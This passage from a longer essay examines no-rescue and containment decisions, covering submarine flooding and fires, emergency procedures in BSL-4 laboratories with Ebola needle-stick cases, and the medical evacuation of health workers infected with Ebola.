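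Was the pause a mistake? If Maness had shut the door at once, the five men would probably have died and 28 would have been left alive. By waiting he kept 33 alive, but he took some risk, q, of never getting the door shut and losing all of them. Waiting was right if

33 × (1 − q) > 28

which means that q had to be below about 15%. The limit would be higher if the next door forward could have saved some of the crew. In the Apollo examples the limit was a few in a million or less, because a million people stood to die outside. On Squalus there were only dozens of people on either side of the door. A trained man watching the water can judge a risk of that size, at least roughly, and Maness seems to have judged it well.

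The men forward knew almost nothing about the men aft. A sister submarine found the telephone buoy that Squalus had released. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Report of Rescue Operations*, an officer on Squalus reported over the telephone that the crew's quarters and both engine rooms had flooded. He was not sure about the aftmost compartment, where no one answered. Doyle, the officer in charge of the dive, wrote in *Statement of USS Squalus Survivor, I* that no sound ever came from aft to suggest that anyone there was alive.

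By then nobody could have reversed the decision, because at that depth the water would have pressed on a door of half a square metre with over 30 tonnes more force than the air on the dry side. The crew could not have opened the door and closed it again. Shutting a door at depth is therefore a very strong precommitment, even without a written rule.

Nine days later the British submarine HMS Thetis flooded on a trial dive in Liverpool Bay, through a torpedo tube that was open to the sea. Papers Past's *Stoker's Evidence* reports the testimony of Leading Stoker Arnold, one of four survivors. Arnold and three others had nearly shut a door against the water when someone pushed to get through. "It was a race", Arnold said, between the people coming through and the people closing the door. The four men closing it do not seem to have waited for anyone, but those coming through made it before the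 door shut. Arnold thought the ship would have been finished if the door had not shut.

### Fires in Soviet submarines

A fire usually leaves more time to decide than a flood, but it spreads past a closed bulkhead more easily, along cables, pipes and air lines.

K-3, the first Soviet nuclear submarine, caught fire in the Norwegian Sea on 8 September 1967. According to Cherkashin and Lukanin's *The Triumph and Tragedy of the Leninskiy Komsomol*, hydraulic fluid ignited in the forward torpedo compartment, and 39 men died in the first two compartments within a few minutes. Aleksandr Leskov, an officer on watch in the control room, answered the intercom and heard men screaming as they burned.

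Pressure was rising in the sealed compartments, which held torpedoes, some with nuclear warheads. Cherkashin and Lukanin write that heat and pressure together could set off the explosive, and that another minute and a half would have been enough. The captain, Yuri Stepanov, ordered the crew to equalise the pressure. When Leskov opened a ventilation valve, smoke rushed into the control room, and a sailor in the hold who had not put on his gas mask properly choked to death. If this account is right, a completely sealed barrier would have destroyed the boat. Stepanov deliberately let smoke through, which killed at least one man outside the burning compartments and did nothing for the men inside them. The estimate of a minute and a half is hard to check, though, and the article is sympathetic to Stepanov.

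Other versions of the fire differ on what happened at the doors:

| Version | How the boundary held or failed | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| An officer inside held the hatch shut | The fire stayed forward because of him | An insider enforced the rule against himself and his shipmates |
| Men outside opened a door to look for the others | Gas came through the door | Rescuers broke the boundary and paid for it |
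| Leskov's account | Gas came through a valve, on the captain's order | The captain breached the boundary to save the boat |

The known physical evidence does not show whether someone inside was holding the hatch shut, the hatch had jammed, or nobody outside would open it. An engineer who went in afterwards found most of the dead massed at the after end of the second compartment, the end closer to the control room. They had probably been trying to get out, which would be equally likely in all three cases.

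A closed compartment kept 12 men alive on the submarine K-19, which caught fire at a depth of 120 metres in February 1972. The boat surfaced, and warships took off the rest of the surviving crew, but conditions in the engine room kept rescuers from reaching the 12 men in the aft torpedo room. A gale delayed the tow, and the men came out after about three weeks. An early attempt to bring them out through the smoke might well have killed them. The fire killed 28 men on board, and two more died after reaching the rescue ships.

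In October 1986 an explosion in a missile tube crippled the submarine K-219 in the Atlantic. When some of the crew were trapped behind a hatch, the captain took advice and then had it opened. Later someone had to shut down the reactor by hand. Sergei Preminin, a 20-year-old seaman, went into the reactor compartment and did so, but the difference in air pressure then held the hatch shut, and he died inside. This is a variant of the entry problem, because the boat's safety depended on someone going in, and his shipmates wanted to let him out but could not.

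Montgomery's *The Komsomolets Disaster* describes four such decisions on the day the submarine was lost in April 1989. Shortly after 11 a.m. a fire broke out in the aftmost compartment, and the seaman on duty there stopped answering the intercom. The chief engineer recommended filling the compartment with freon, a gas that smothers fire. The captain, Yevgeniy Vanin, delayed because the gas would smother the seaman too, then reluctantly gave the order. A system of this kind had suffocated nine men on another Soviet submarine in 1980, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Families of Russian Sub Casualties Need Help* (2005).

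By the time Vanin acted, the fire was beyond containment. His hesitation may not have been what lost the submarine, because high-pressure air from a broken line was feeding the fire, and the gas might not have put it out at any stage. According to Montgomery, the line burst first and started the fire, but according to an article from the Naval Submarine League, a fire in electrical equipment ruptured the line. The article faults Vanin for using high-pressure air to surface, which sent more of it into the burning compartment. The delay lasted less than ten minutes on Montgomery's timeline, and the air probably did more damage than the delay.

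By noon nobody had heard from the nine men in the reactor compartment. Two officers put on breathing gear, opened the hatch and brought out two men alive. Others brought two men out of the next compartment, and one of them survived. The lack of contact had not meant that everyone inside was dead. Opening those hatches probably added little to the danger, because the fire had already spread past closed hatches through the cableways, and carbon monoxide had got into the air line that fed the crew's emergency masks.

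A little after 5 p.m. the boat began to sink, with Vanin and several others still below. The last man on the bridge shut the hatch on them because the sea would have drowned them if it had stayed open. They climbed into an escape capsule and closed its hatch, and Vanin counted five men where there should have been six. Then they heard knocking. They had almost no time left, and the capsule's hatch was the only barrier protecting them, but they tried to open it. They were too late. The capsule eventually tore free and shot to the surface, where it flooded, and only one of the five got out.

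In July 2019, a fire killed 14 men on Losharik, a small Russian submarine. There is no reliable public account of who was behind which door, which makes the fire less useful as a case here. The War Zone's *Veteran U.S. Navy Submariners Explain Why Fire Is So Deadly* says that heat and smoke on a single-level boat like this one spread sideways, straight towards the crew, leaving them very little time to put on masks. The War Zone's *Watch Russian Submariners Train To Escape A Burning Submarine* says the crew reportedly used emergency breathing gear as they fought the fire.

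### USS Fitzgerald, 2017

At about 1.30 a.m. on 17 June 2017, a container ship struck USS Fitzgerald off Japan and tore a hole about 13 by 17 feet below the waterline. Water poured into Berthing 2, a sleeping space where there were 35 sailors. Survivors estimated that it was nearly full within 30 to 60 seconds. The space measured about 29 by 40 feet and was 10 feet high, so the water must have come in at roughly 6 to 11 tonnes a second.

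The sailors lined up in fairly good order for a ladder on the port side, which led up to an open scuttle. The water was already waist-deep when the third sailor reached the ladder. Two sailors stayed at the bottom to help the others until the water rose to the top of the compartment and forced them up too. Before they climbed, they looked through the water and saw nobody. From the landing above, they reached back down into the dark and pulled out two more men who were completely underwater.

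According to the U.S. Navy inquiry, water then began to reach the landing from Berthing 1, the sleeping space one deck up. The two sailors stayed where they were, and one of them again put his arms through the scuttle to feel for anyone. Another sailor brought a wrench to tighten the hatch, which was leaking at the sides. The three shouted down into the compartment, but they heard no answer and saw no shadows moving. When water began shooting up through the scuttle, they tried to close it, but the force of the water prevented them. They left it partly open, climbed to the main deck and shut the hatch and scuttle there.

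So they stopped when they had no sign of life from below and the water was driving them out. They did not shut the scuttle on anyone they could see or hear. Twenty-seven sailors escaped by the port ladder, and one more got out on the starboard side after losing consciousness underwater. Divers later found six of the seven dead on the starboard side, where the sea had come in, and the seventh, Gary Rehm, just inside the bathroom, behind a closed door. During the escape Rehm had pushed a shipmate out from under a falling locker. Bodies can drift, but the places where these seven were found give no reason to think that a longer wait at the scuttle would have saved anyone.

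The waiting also did the ship very little harm. Water was rising into Berthing 1 through a starboard ladderway that had no hatch, so closing the port scuttle earlier would not have kept that space dry. The three sailors did close another hatch above the landing, and having a second boundary like that makes it safer to hold the first one open for longer.

The officers directing damage control did not know that anyone was missing from Berthing 2. Roll calls showed two sailors missing at 2.25 a.m. and four at 3.16. The accurate count of seven came only at 5.40, more than four hours after the collision. But the three sailors trapped in Sonar Control radioed for help. A team found a few inches of water on top of the escape hatch above them, opened it anyway, and helped them at about 2.15. Opening the hatch fits the American guidance, because so little water was unlikely to spread far.

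### How far the rule held

The table compares the main decisions. In each flood, some people got through a door before others shut it or had to retreat to the next one.

| Vessel | Time available | Who decided | What they knew about those inside | Effect of waiting or opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squalus, 1939 | Seconds | One junior sailor | Five men calling; others somewhere aft | Five men saved |
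| Thetis, 1939 | Seconds | Four men at the door | Someone was pushing through | Those at the door got through |
| K-3, 1967 | Minutes at most | The captain | Screams over the intercom | The valve may have saved the boat; one man died |
| K-19, 1972 | About three weeks | Rescuers outside | Men cut off aft | Waiting worked; 12 men lived |
| K-219, 1986 | Unclear | The captain | Men trapped; later, one man in the reactor compartment | Hatch opened for the first group; impossible for Preminin |
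| Komsomolets, 1989 | About an hour | The captain, then two officers | Nine men silent | Two of the nine found alive |
| Fitzgerald, 2017 | Under a minute before the space nearly filled | Two sailors, then three | Nobody visible or answering | Two men pulled from underwater |

Sailors therefore do not always follow a no-rescue rule. Maness delayed shutting the boundary by a few seconds, and the sailors on Fitzgerald by somewhat longer. Between them they saved at least seven people without losing a ship. Where a fire allowed time for discussion, Soviet captains and officers often opened the hatch. Sailors kept much more consistently to a looser rule, that the boundary must be shut before it is too late. A sailor can follow that rule and still be humane, provided he can see the water coming.

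Such a rule is also relatively easy to keep at sea. In most of these cases, opening the door would have saved nobody by the end, and the person at the door usually shared the danger. If Maness had failed to shut it, he would very probably have drowned along with the men he was trying to help, and the same is true of Arnold on Thetis. Within seconds, fear for oneself and one's friends on the dry side counters the wish to rescue. NASA's doctors would not have felt that pressure if they had moved a dying astronaut to hospital, because most of the harm would have come later, and to strangers. Naval experience is therefore only weak evidence that people will leave others to die to protect a population they cannot see.

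The testimony is biased too. On Squalus, every witness was on the dry side of the door, so none could know whether a sixth man had been two steps from it when it closed. Preble's statement, addressed to the captain, praises the coolness of the captain and crew at length. There is also a bias in the opposite direction, since someone who held a door open too long and lost the whole ship would have left no account. The Fitzgerald inquiry is better evidence, because 28 people who had been inside the compartment survived to describe it, and divers recorded where the dead lay.

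### Rescue by another route

Before Squalus, no submarine crew had been rescued from deeper than 60 feet, according to a documentary quoted in *How the Men on a Navy Submarine Survived After Sinking 240 Feet*. If a boat sank in deeper water and could not surface, shutting a door inside it would normally have left some of the crew to drown and only delayed the deaths of the rest.

The loss of Thetis was close to that. Ninety-nine of the 103 people aboard died, though several compartments were still dry. The submarine had breathing sets for the ascent and an escape chamber, a small space that men could flood and then leave through a hatch. Arnold, one of the survivors, told the inquiry that the air had turned bad by 11 p.m., and that by the next morning men had headaches and trouble breathing. Two officers got out. Then four men, all very weak, went into the chamber together. After twenty minutes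 nothing had happened, so Arnold drained it and found three of them dead. Arnold and one other man escaped later. Arnold thought at least half a dozen of those left behind were fit enough to try, but nobody followed. People can use escape gear of this kind only while they can still think and move, and fewer of them can do so the longer they wait for help from above.

The men on Squalus faced the same choice. They had individual breathing devices called lungs, but the officers on the surface told them to rest and wait for a rescue chamber. Momsen (1939), in *Rescue and Salvage of USS Squalus*, called the situation delicate. The chamber was safer if it worked, but while the men waited, cold, gas, hunger and lack of sleep would weaken them in case they later had to swim to the surface. Momsen, who had helped develop both devices, was in charge of the divers.

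The chamber was a pear-shaped steel vessel ten feet high, with a closed upper compartment for passengers and an open lower one. After a diver attached a wire to the submarine's hatch, the chamber's operators wound it in with an air motor, pulling the chamber down to a flat steel ring around the hatch. They blew the water out of the lower compartment with compressed air, then suddenly released the air to the surface through a hose. The sea now pressed the chamber against the ring with a force of about 175 tons, and a rubber gasket made the joint watertight. The operators could then open the submarine's hatch without letting in water.

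The chamber brought up all 33 survivors in four trips, carrying groups of seven, nine, nine and eight. On the last trip, one wire jammed on its reel, and the wire for hauling the chamber up began to break strand by strand. The crew above lowered the chamber to the seabed to save what was left of the wire, waited four and a half hours, and then pulled the chamber up by hand. The survivors had spent nearly 40 hours in the cold, but none was seriously harmed.

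American submarines had hatches fitted for the chamber at both ends, so a sailor who shut a door in the middle of the boat no longer cut off the only way out for those behind it. As long as their compartment stayed dry and their air lasted, rescuers could reach them from outside without opening that door. After the last survivors came up from Squalus, Momsen sent the chamber down to the after hatch to look for the other 26. The operators raised the hatch an inch and found only water.

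The chamber could not have changed Maness's decision about the five men in the flooding compartment, because they would have drowned long before it arrived. It matters more for people in a dry compartment next to one that is flooded or on fire. The U.S. Naval Institute describes the case of S-178, a Soviet submarine that sank in less than ten seconds after a collision near Vladivostok. Thirty-two men died, but 22 survived for two days in the dark at 115 feet, and divers and two rescue submarines came for them. Fitzgerald had no comparable help. It carried no divers or diving equipment, and divers first entered Berthing 2 more than a day after the collision, when the ship was back in port.

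This sort of rescue is possible only if someone has funded the equipment in advance. Momsen recommended a diving bell in a letter to the Navy in 1926. He later moved to the bureau that had received the letter and found it there unanswered. The Navy approved the project only after the submarine S-4 sank in 1927, killing everyone aboard. Momsen said the bell might have saved some of them.

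## Laboratories for the most dangerous pathogens

Momsen's rescue chamber brought men out of the sunken Squalus without letting the sea in. Laboratories that handle Ebola virus face a similar problem at the end of every shift, when staff must leave without letting the virus out. They work at *biosafety level 4* (BSL-4), the strictest level, which is for often lethal pathogens that usually lack a vaccine or treatment. Real emergency plans assume that a sick or injured worker will come out, unlike films in which an alarm sounds and the doors lock everyone inside. The plans mostly cover what has to happen on the way out.

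The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health publish the main American guidance, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*. Its foreword calls it advisory, but federal inspectors use it, and CDC's *Inspection Checklist for BSL-4 Suit Laboratories* lists specific features alongside the legal duty to contain the pathogen. The details of emergency procedures are in each laboratory's own plans. Boston University, which runs a BSL-4 laboratory on its medical campus, submitted detailed manuals to Boston's public health commission when it applied for a permit. Other laboratories may do some things differently.

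### A shift in the suit laboratory

In some BSL-4 laboratories, staff handle pathogens through gloves in a line of sealed cabinets, much as NASA's technicians handled Moon rocks. According to *Decontamination Validation of the BSL-4 Chemical Disinfectant Deluge Shower System*, most of these laboratories instead enclose the worker in a sealed suit, because a person in a suit can see and move better.

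A researcher arriving for work takes off everything except eyeglasses and puts on scrubs and socks, according to *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*. The next layer is a one-piece plastic suit with gloves taped to its sleeves. The researcher checks the seams and gloves for damage, then passes through an airtight door into a chemical shower and through a second airtight door into the laboratory. To breathe, the researcher plugs one of the hoses hanging from the ceiling into the suit.

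Differences in air pressure provide much of the containment. As in NASA's quarantine trailer, fans keep the pressure in the laboratory lower than outside. The air hose keeps the pressure in the suit higher than in the laboratory, so air flows out through any small hole. Compressors supply the hoses, with cylinders in reserve. CDC expects the reserve to last long enough for everyone inside to leave safely.

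Leaving a BSL-4 laboratory takes a while. Boston University's *BSL-4 Biosafety Manual* (2014) describes a seven-minute chemical shower, with three minutes of disinfectant and four of rinsing. The worker then takes off the suit, undresses in an inner changing room, showers again and dresses in an outer room.

Staff follow a two-person guideline, which the university says is in case of a medical emergency. They all learn first aid and cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) and have a medical examination every year. Anyone who feels unwell must stay out that day. NASA screened its quarantine staff for the same purpose, but at Boston each worker also has a potential rescuer already inside, suited and breathing clean air.

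### Locked doors and fires

The airtight doors have inflatable gaskets and magnetic locks, and many are interlocked so that one will not open until another has closed. But some doors have an emergency button under a cover. Holding it down deflates the gasket, releases the magnet and sets off an alarm in the control room. If the fans can no longer maintain the pressure differences, the system shuts airtight dampers in the ventilation ducts and warns the staff. This seals off the air but leaves people a way out, roughly the reverse of what happens in the film version.

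In an emergency, procedures keep people from leaving immediately. A red strobe light warns of an immediate threat to life, such as a fire or a failure of the breathing air, but in a fire workers still have to secure infectious material and leave by the normal route. Boston University's *National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratory Comprehensive Emergency Management Plan* (2024) states that people in containment "cannot simply leave" when ordered to evacuate. They may first have to return animals to their cages or kill them, and lock away or neutralise biological samples. The stated aim is to get out "safely and as fast as possible, while maintaining biosafety and biosecurity".

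That sentence does not rank the two aims. They would not conflict in most fires, because the laboratory has a mist system that starts automatically at about 68°C and a backup sprinkler system that the fire department can turn on by hand. But they could conflict if fire were spreading towards the exit and the normal shower had failed. The university requires workers to operate a backup shower by hand before they leave. CDC's inspectors also look for a backup, such as a tank that feeds disinfectant by gravity, and their checklist mentions an emergency exit. The rules therefore allow a shortened decontamination, but make no similar provision for leaving without any.

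A worker with flames close behind would probably stop under the shower if it took half a minute. If it took much longer, the worker could disobey by using the emergency button, and the builders must have known that when they installed it. The arrangement is therefore a weak precommitment to containment, apparently on purpose.

The rule for entering is stricter. Only people with security clearance, medical clearance and hands-on training may enter the BSL-4 suites. The university's plan applies this to outside responders too, with "no exceptions" unless staff have shut the facility down, stowed the pathogens securely and decontaminated the area, so firefighters have to wait until then. If one worker collapses, the partner can bring that person out. If bad air or an explosion disables both, the university relies on a team of its own trained and cleared staff, who may go in under the most severe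 circumstances.

This rule limits who may attempt a rescue, and is the closest Boston's plans come to a no-rescue rule. It is well justified because an untrained rescuer may become a second casualty or carry the pathogen out. But someone could still die waiting for rescue at three in the morning, when the nearest cleared person may be at home. The university reduces that risk by requiring written approval for work outside normal hours and applying the two-person guideline then too.

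With enough warning, which a fire does not give, staff can also remove the hazard. The university may destroy its stocks of the most dangerous pathogens as a catastrophic hurricane approaches. The laboratory would then have much less to contain, and nobody would have to choose between keeping it sealed and rescuing someone trapped inside.

### When a worker collapses

Boston University's *Disease Surveillance Plan* (2014) sets out how to remove an unconscious or badly injured worker. Colleagues stabilise the casualty, call the control centre, and wheel the casualty to the anteroom entrance on an extraction vehicle. There they disinfect the outside of the suit, remove it, and move the person into the anteroom to wait for an ambulance crew. The 2024 plan also aims to hand the crew a "clean patient". Throughout the rescue, the partner must consider the casualty's air supply, because a suit without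 a hose holds only a little air.

Containment comes first in these steps, since washing comes before the ambulance, but for most emergencies the delay matters little. A broken leg can wait seven minutes, and so can many faints. The delay is more dangerous in cardiac arrest, because a patient's chance of survival falls by several percentage points with each minute before a defibrillator shock. The partner can press on the chest through the suit, but defibrillator pads have to go on bare skin.

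Suppose that skipping the wash would raise the casualty's chance of survival by 30 percentage points. Suppose also that, if virus on the suit started an outbreak, it would kill 100 people before health officials stopped it. By the reasoning used for the Apollo capsule, skipping the wash is right if the chance of starting such an outbreak is below

0.3 / 100 = 0.003

or 3 in 1,000. A worker who collapsed while writing labels might well be under that limit. One who fell into the blood of an infected monkey might not. For a virus that would kill a million people, the limit drops to 3 in 10 million, and nobody standing over a casualty could judge so small a risk. Three minutes of disinfectant without the rinse might be a sensible compromise, since it removes most of the danger for less than half the delay, although the rescuers would then have to handle a suit wet with chemicals.

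The total rescue time matters more than the length of the shower. A small person may have to move a large one, both in bulky suits, through doors that open only after their gaskets deflate. Boston University requires an exercise of its emergency plan at least once a year and has run full-scale exercises with the city's responders. In the third edition of its biosafety manual (2004), the World Health Organization calls for training in emergency extraction from BSL-4 laboratories. *Biosafety Level 4 Laboratory User Training Program, China* describes a programme that uses non-infectious materials to teach trainees emergency plans and how to use the suit. But measured times from drills with an unconscious suited worker do not seem to be public, so it is hard to say whether the barrier would delay a cardiac patient's treatment by two minutes or twenty.

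### Torn gloves and needles

A torn suit is usually much less serious than a collapse. Air blows out through the hole, and a tear does not prove that anything got in. On 31 May 2025 a worker in Boston's BSL-4 laboratory tore a suit glove. Boston University's *Potential Exposure Incident Summary Report Q2 2025* (2025) lists the tear as a non-exposure, along with an unspecified near miss twelve days earlier. The university reported both incidents to the city's health commission and retrained the employees.

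A needle can carry virus through a worker's glove and skin. The worker then goes through the usual decontamination shower and calls the occupational health service, but the shower can't remove virus that is already in the blood. The risk to other people appears to be low until the fever begins. The university's 2014 plan quotes CDC guidance that no viral haemorrhagic fever, the group of diseases that includes Ebola, had ever been reported in someone whose only contact with a patient was during the incubation period, the two days to three weeks before the patient's fever began.

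Virus on a worker's suit can infect others immediately, but staff can wash it off. They can't remove virus from inside the worker's body, but an infected worker endangers nobody else for at least a day or two, which leaves time to move the person to an isolation bed before the first fever. NASA could not rely on disinfection or on such a delay, because it did not know whether disinfectant would kill a lunar organism or how long an infected astronaut would take to become contagious.

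The Boston plan sorts casualties by exposure and urgency. An exposed worker who can walk and has no urgent injury goes to an isolation unit at Boston Medical Center by a route that avoids the emergency department. A worker with a heart attack or heavy bleeding, but no suspected exposure, goes to the emergency department. Neither category covers someone who is both exposed and urgently injured, which could happen in an explosion. For that person, the plan puts treatment ahead of perfect containment. Responders judge whether the injuries require immediate transport, and if so they send the patient to the emergency department with instructions for isolation and advice on protecting the staff.

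Under the 2014 plan, the laboratory can isolate a worker only if the city's health commission reviews and agrees to it, in consultation with the laboratory's managers and doctors. If a worker refuses to go to hospital, the board of health where that person lives decides. Some exposed workers may go home and be monitored for fever. The sixth edition of the national manual has since encouraged doctors to assess the risk that an exposure took place separately from the risk that it will lead to disease, according to *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), prepared by the biosafety association ABSA International.

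### Four needle-sticks

On 5 November 1976 Geoffrey Platt, who worked at the British microbiological laboratory at Porton Down, pricked his thumb while handling liver from a guinea pig infected with the newly discovered Ebola virus. He pulled off his glove and put his thumb in disinfectant. Nobody could find a puncture, even with a magnifying lens. Doctors kept him under observation, and when he developed a fever on the sixth day they moved him to Coppetts Wood Hospital in London, where he lay in a plastic isolator kept at low pressure. Staff reached him through its walls and gave him interferon, a protein the body makes to fight viruses, and serum from people who had survived the disease. He recovered after a long convalescence, and nobody else caught the virus. His doctors published the case in the *British Medical Journal* the following year.

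In February 2004 a virologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick was injecting mice that carried a strain of Ebola virus. A mouse kicked the syringe, and the needle went through the virologist's gloves. Army doctors later reported in *Emerging Infectious Diseases* that the virologist squeezed the puncture and went through the chemical shower before anyone could clean the wound properly. The virologist was following the decontamination rule, which delayed first aid for a possible Ebola infection.

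The institute's medical staff thought infection unlikely but admitted the virologist to its containment suite, a small hospital ward built to BSL-4 standards and nicknamed "the Slammer". Nurses and doctors entered in the same kind of pressurised suit worn in the laboratories. They looked into experimental drugs but used none, because the patient never fell ill, and after 21 days the virologist went home. There was no infection, so we can learn little from the case about whether the suite would have contained one. It does show that an institution with a proper ward will use it for a small risk when that means isolating someone for three weeks.

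Antonina Presnyakova worked at Vektor, a virology institute in Siberia that was once part of the Soviet biological weapons programme. On 5 May 2004 she pricked her hand with a syringe she had used on guinea pigs infected with Ebola virus. She promptly went into an isolation hospital, apparently because the institute and its doctors decided she should, and received intensive treatment. She died on 19 May, and none of her contacts became infected. Vektor was slow to inform the World Health Organization, and some specialists complained that this had deprived her of outside advice on treatment.

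In March 2009, a scientist at the Bernhard Nocht Institute for Tropical Medicine in Hamburg pricked a finger with a syringe containing Ebola virus. Specialists in several countries conferred by telephone and recommended an experimental vaccine that had protected monkeys after exposure but had never been given to a person. Canada sent a dose, and doctors injected it 48 hours after the accident, with the scientist's agreement. Within a day the scientist developed a fever that could have been the start of Ebola, but tests found only the vaccine virus in the blood. The doctors kept the scientist under hospital observation for three weeks, and neither the scientist nor anyone else developed the disease. It is still unknown whether the vaccine prevented an infection or the scientist was never infected.

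These four accidents led to two infections, one death and no onward transmission. None of them required leaving an exposed worker in the laboratory to protect the public. But the sample is very small and includes only people who felt the needle and reported it.

### A barrier that moves with the patient

In all these cases, staff put a second barrier around the patient before opening the first. It can be a hospital room with filtered air, as at Fort Detrick, or a plastic tent on a frame, as in London. Transport crews have since used tent isolators to fly Ebola patients home. With a second barrier in place, the people in charge can rescue the patient without breaking containment, provided the patient survives the few minutes of washing in between.

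In 1969 NASA was prepared to send a critically ill astronaut to hospital, but it had no sealed stretcher or prepared ward to contain an infection. Both would have cost little compared with the rest of the Apollo programme, and they would have greatly reduced the risk from the medical exception without a no-rescue rule.

The beds, isolators and trained staff for a second barrier have to be in place before an accident, and most of the time they stand idle. Isolation wards also hold very few people. If an explosion exposes thirty-two people, a ward that can nurse two does nothing for the other thirty. A nurse who enters the isolation suite also takes on part of the risk that the laboratory worker took, so the entry problem returns at the hospital.

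A stricter response to reported exposures may also produce fewer reports, because it gives workers an incentive to keep quiet. A worker who thinks a needle only grazed a glove knows that reporting it may mean three weeks alone in a sealed room, and one who says nothing will almost always turn out to be fine. A laboratory can reduce this effect by letting workers watch for fever at home after minor incidents and by paying the costs of isolation. Boston University commits to paying for the support services that an isolation plan requires if no insurer will.

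In December 2003 a researcher in Taipei caught SARS while cleaning up spilled waste in a BSL-4 laboratory without full protection. He flew to Singapore for a conference before he had symptoms. After he came home with a fever, he concealed it, staying in his house for several days before going to hospital. Nobody else caught the disease. A few months later, a student caught SARS at the national virology institute in Beijing, where staff had been handling virus that they wrongly believed to be dead. The student's mother and a nurse caught it, the nurse passed it to others, and the mother died. That laboratory was not BSL-4, but the student had no accident to report, so an isolation suite of any standard would have gone unused while the student travelled by train.

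When nobody notices an exposure, laboratories have to look for illness. Boston requires supervisors to report any unplanned absence of more than two days. Its BSL-4 workers carry a card listing the pathogens they handle, for use by outside doctors. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Occupational Health Program*, guidance from the American regulator of dangerous pathogens, recommends encouraging workers to seek a medical evaluation for any symptoms they suspect come from their work. These measures depend on someone connecting an ordinary fever with a laboratory, and by then the patient may already be contagious.

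The system also depends on a trustworthy partner. In late April 2025 the National Institutes of Health stopped research at its high-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick, citing safety concerns about its staff. Press reports, relying on an unnamed official, said that one worker had poked a hole in another's protective equipment during a quarrel. If so, the danger came from the person who, under the two-person guideline, is supposed to pull a colleague out.

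## Infected health workers in Ebola outbreaks

A laboratory can keep an isolation bed ready for a worker who pricks a finger, but in an Ebola outbreak hundreds of doctors and nurses may catch the virus from their patients, often in districts that have no such bed. *Medical evacuation* means moving a sick or injured person out of the danger area to better care, and for foreign staff it usually means carrying the virus to another country. Someone has to choose which infected workers are flown out, and health workers must decide whether to go in without knowing if they would be among them.

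### Care on a time limit

Ebola spreads through direct contact with the body fluids of someone who is already sick, not through the air, as the UK Health Security Agency's *UK providing specialist care to aid worker with Ebola* (2026) explains. Symptoms appear after 8 to 10 days on average. Patients carry more virus as they get sicker, so those who need the most nursing are also the most likely to infect people who touch them.

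In a treatment unit, staff enter the patients' area only in a suit, hood, goggles and two pairs of gloves. They soon tire and overheat in tropical heat, and tiredness makes mistakes more likely, especially when they take the suit off. In 2014, units in West Africa commonly limited each entry to about an hour, and sometimes less. A nurse whose time is up has to leave even if a patient is calling, so the limit works as a small no-rescue rule. It protects both the nurse and the people who will need care the next day.

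As a result, patients miss care. Someone too weak to hold a cup may go hours without drinking. At the worst point in Monrovia, Liberia's capital, staff of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) had about a minute for each patient. *Clinical features of suspected Ebola cases referred to the Moyamba ETC*, a study of a unit in Sierra Leone where 58% of Ebola patients died, describes examinations as difficult and incomplete. It also notes that in other studies more than 30% of patients had failing kidneys and abnormal potassium levels, which doctors can hardly manage without blood tests. Units had no agreed minimum standard of care either. According to *Priorities, Barriers, and Facilitators towards International Guidelines*, treatment varied between units and over time.

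### From Yambuku to Kinshasa, 1976

In 1976 an unidentified disease broke out around a Catholic mission hospital at Yambuku, in the north of what was then Zaire. The health minister sent Jean-Jacques Muyembe, a Congolese virologist, to investigate. In *Jean-Jacques Muyembe Tamfum* (2018), an interview with Fiona Fleck, Muyembe recalls finding most of the nurses dead and nearly all the patients gone. He suspected typhoid and took blood samples with his bare hands.

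One of the mission's Belgian nuns had a fever. Muyembe proposed taking her to the capital, Kinshasa, because nobody in Yambuku could diagnose the disease. She objected that people were "going to think that I'm escaping because of the disease", but he persuaded her to come. Scientists in Antwerp then isolated the Ebola virus from her blood.

Two nuns who had travelled together died of Ebola in a Kinshasa hospital. Mayinga N'Seka, a young nurse who had cared for them, caught the virus there. After she fell ill, she spent about two days moving around the city, visiting a government office for travel papers and waiting in the emergency department of a large hospital. She also died. Health officials traced and quarantined dozens of her contacts, and none of them fell ill.

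It is hard to tell how close Kinshasa, a city of about two million, came to an outbreak. Most people with Ebola infect nobody, particularly early in the illness, but a few infect many. In the outbreak at Nzara, Sudan, the same year, investigators traced 69% of cases to one factory worker, according to the review *The Ebola virus*. One patient infecting nobody is therefore weak evidence that the city was safe. A sick nurse in a crowded waiting room could easily have started several chains of infection, though officials were already looking for cases and might have stopped the spread.

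No rule covered the transfer. Moving a patient to the capital was probably a mistake, because Muyembe had seen that an unknown disease had killed most of the nurses at the Yambuku hospital. A blood sample could have been sent without her. But if she had stayed, the hospital would have had almost no staff to care for her, and if the disease had been typhoid, as Muyembe suspected, the transfer would have been sensible.

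### Four patients in 2014

The West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016 caused at least 28,616 cases and 11,310 deaths, almost all in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. More than 800 of those infected were health workers.

In late July 2014 two Americans at a mission hospital in Monrovia tested positive for Ebola. Kent Brantly was a doctor with the Christian charity Samaritan's Purse, and Nancy Writebol, who worked for another mission, disinfected staff as they left the ward. Their organisations wanted them home, and the US State Department helped arrange flights with Phoenix Air, a private company that could carry one patient at a time in a plastic isolation tent inside a small jet. Emory University Hospital in Atlanta agreed to treat them. It had kept an isolation unit for twelve years, mainly for staff of the nearby CDC. Brantly arrived on 2 August and Writebol on 5 August, and both recovered.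 *Ebola Virus Disease* (Stephens, Ribner and colleagues, 2015) lists waste disposal among the problems that Emory had not foreseen.

Many Americans objected to the flights, and Emory received angry calls and messages. Donald Trump, then a businessman, wrote on Twitter that people who go to faraway places to help are great but "must suffer the consequences", which is a no-rescue rule. In another message he said doctors should treat the patients "at the highest level, over there", but in August 2014 nobody in Monrovia could provide a ventilator or dialysis for an Ebola patient. Emory's head nurse replied in the *Washington Post* that the hospital had trained for years for such patients and could treat them safely.

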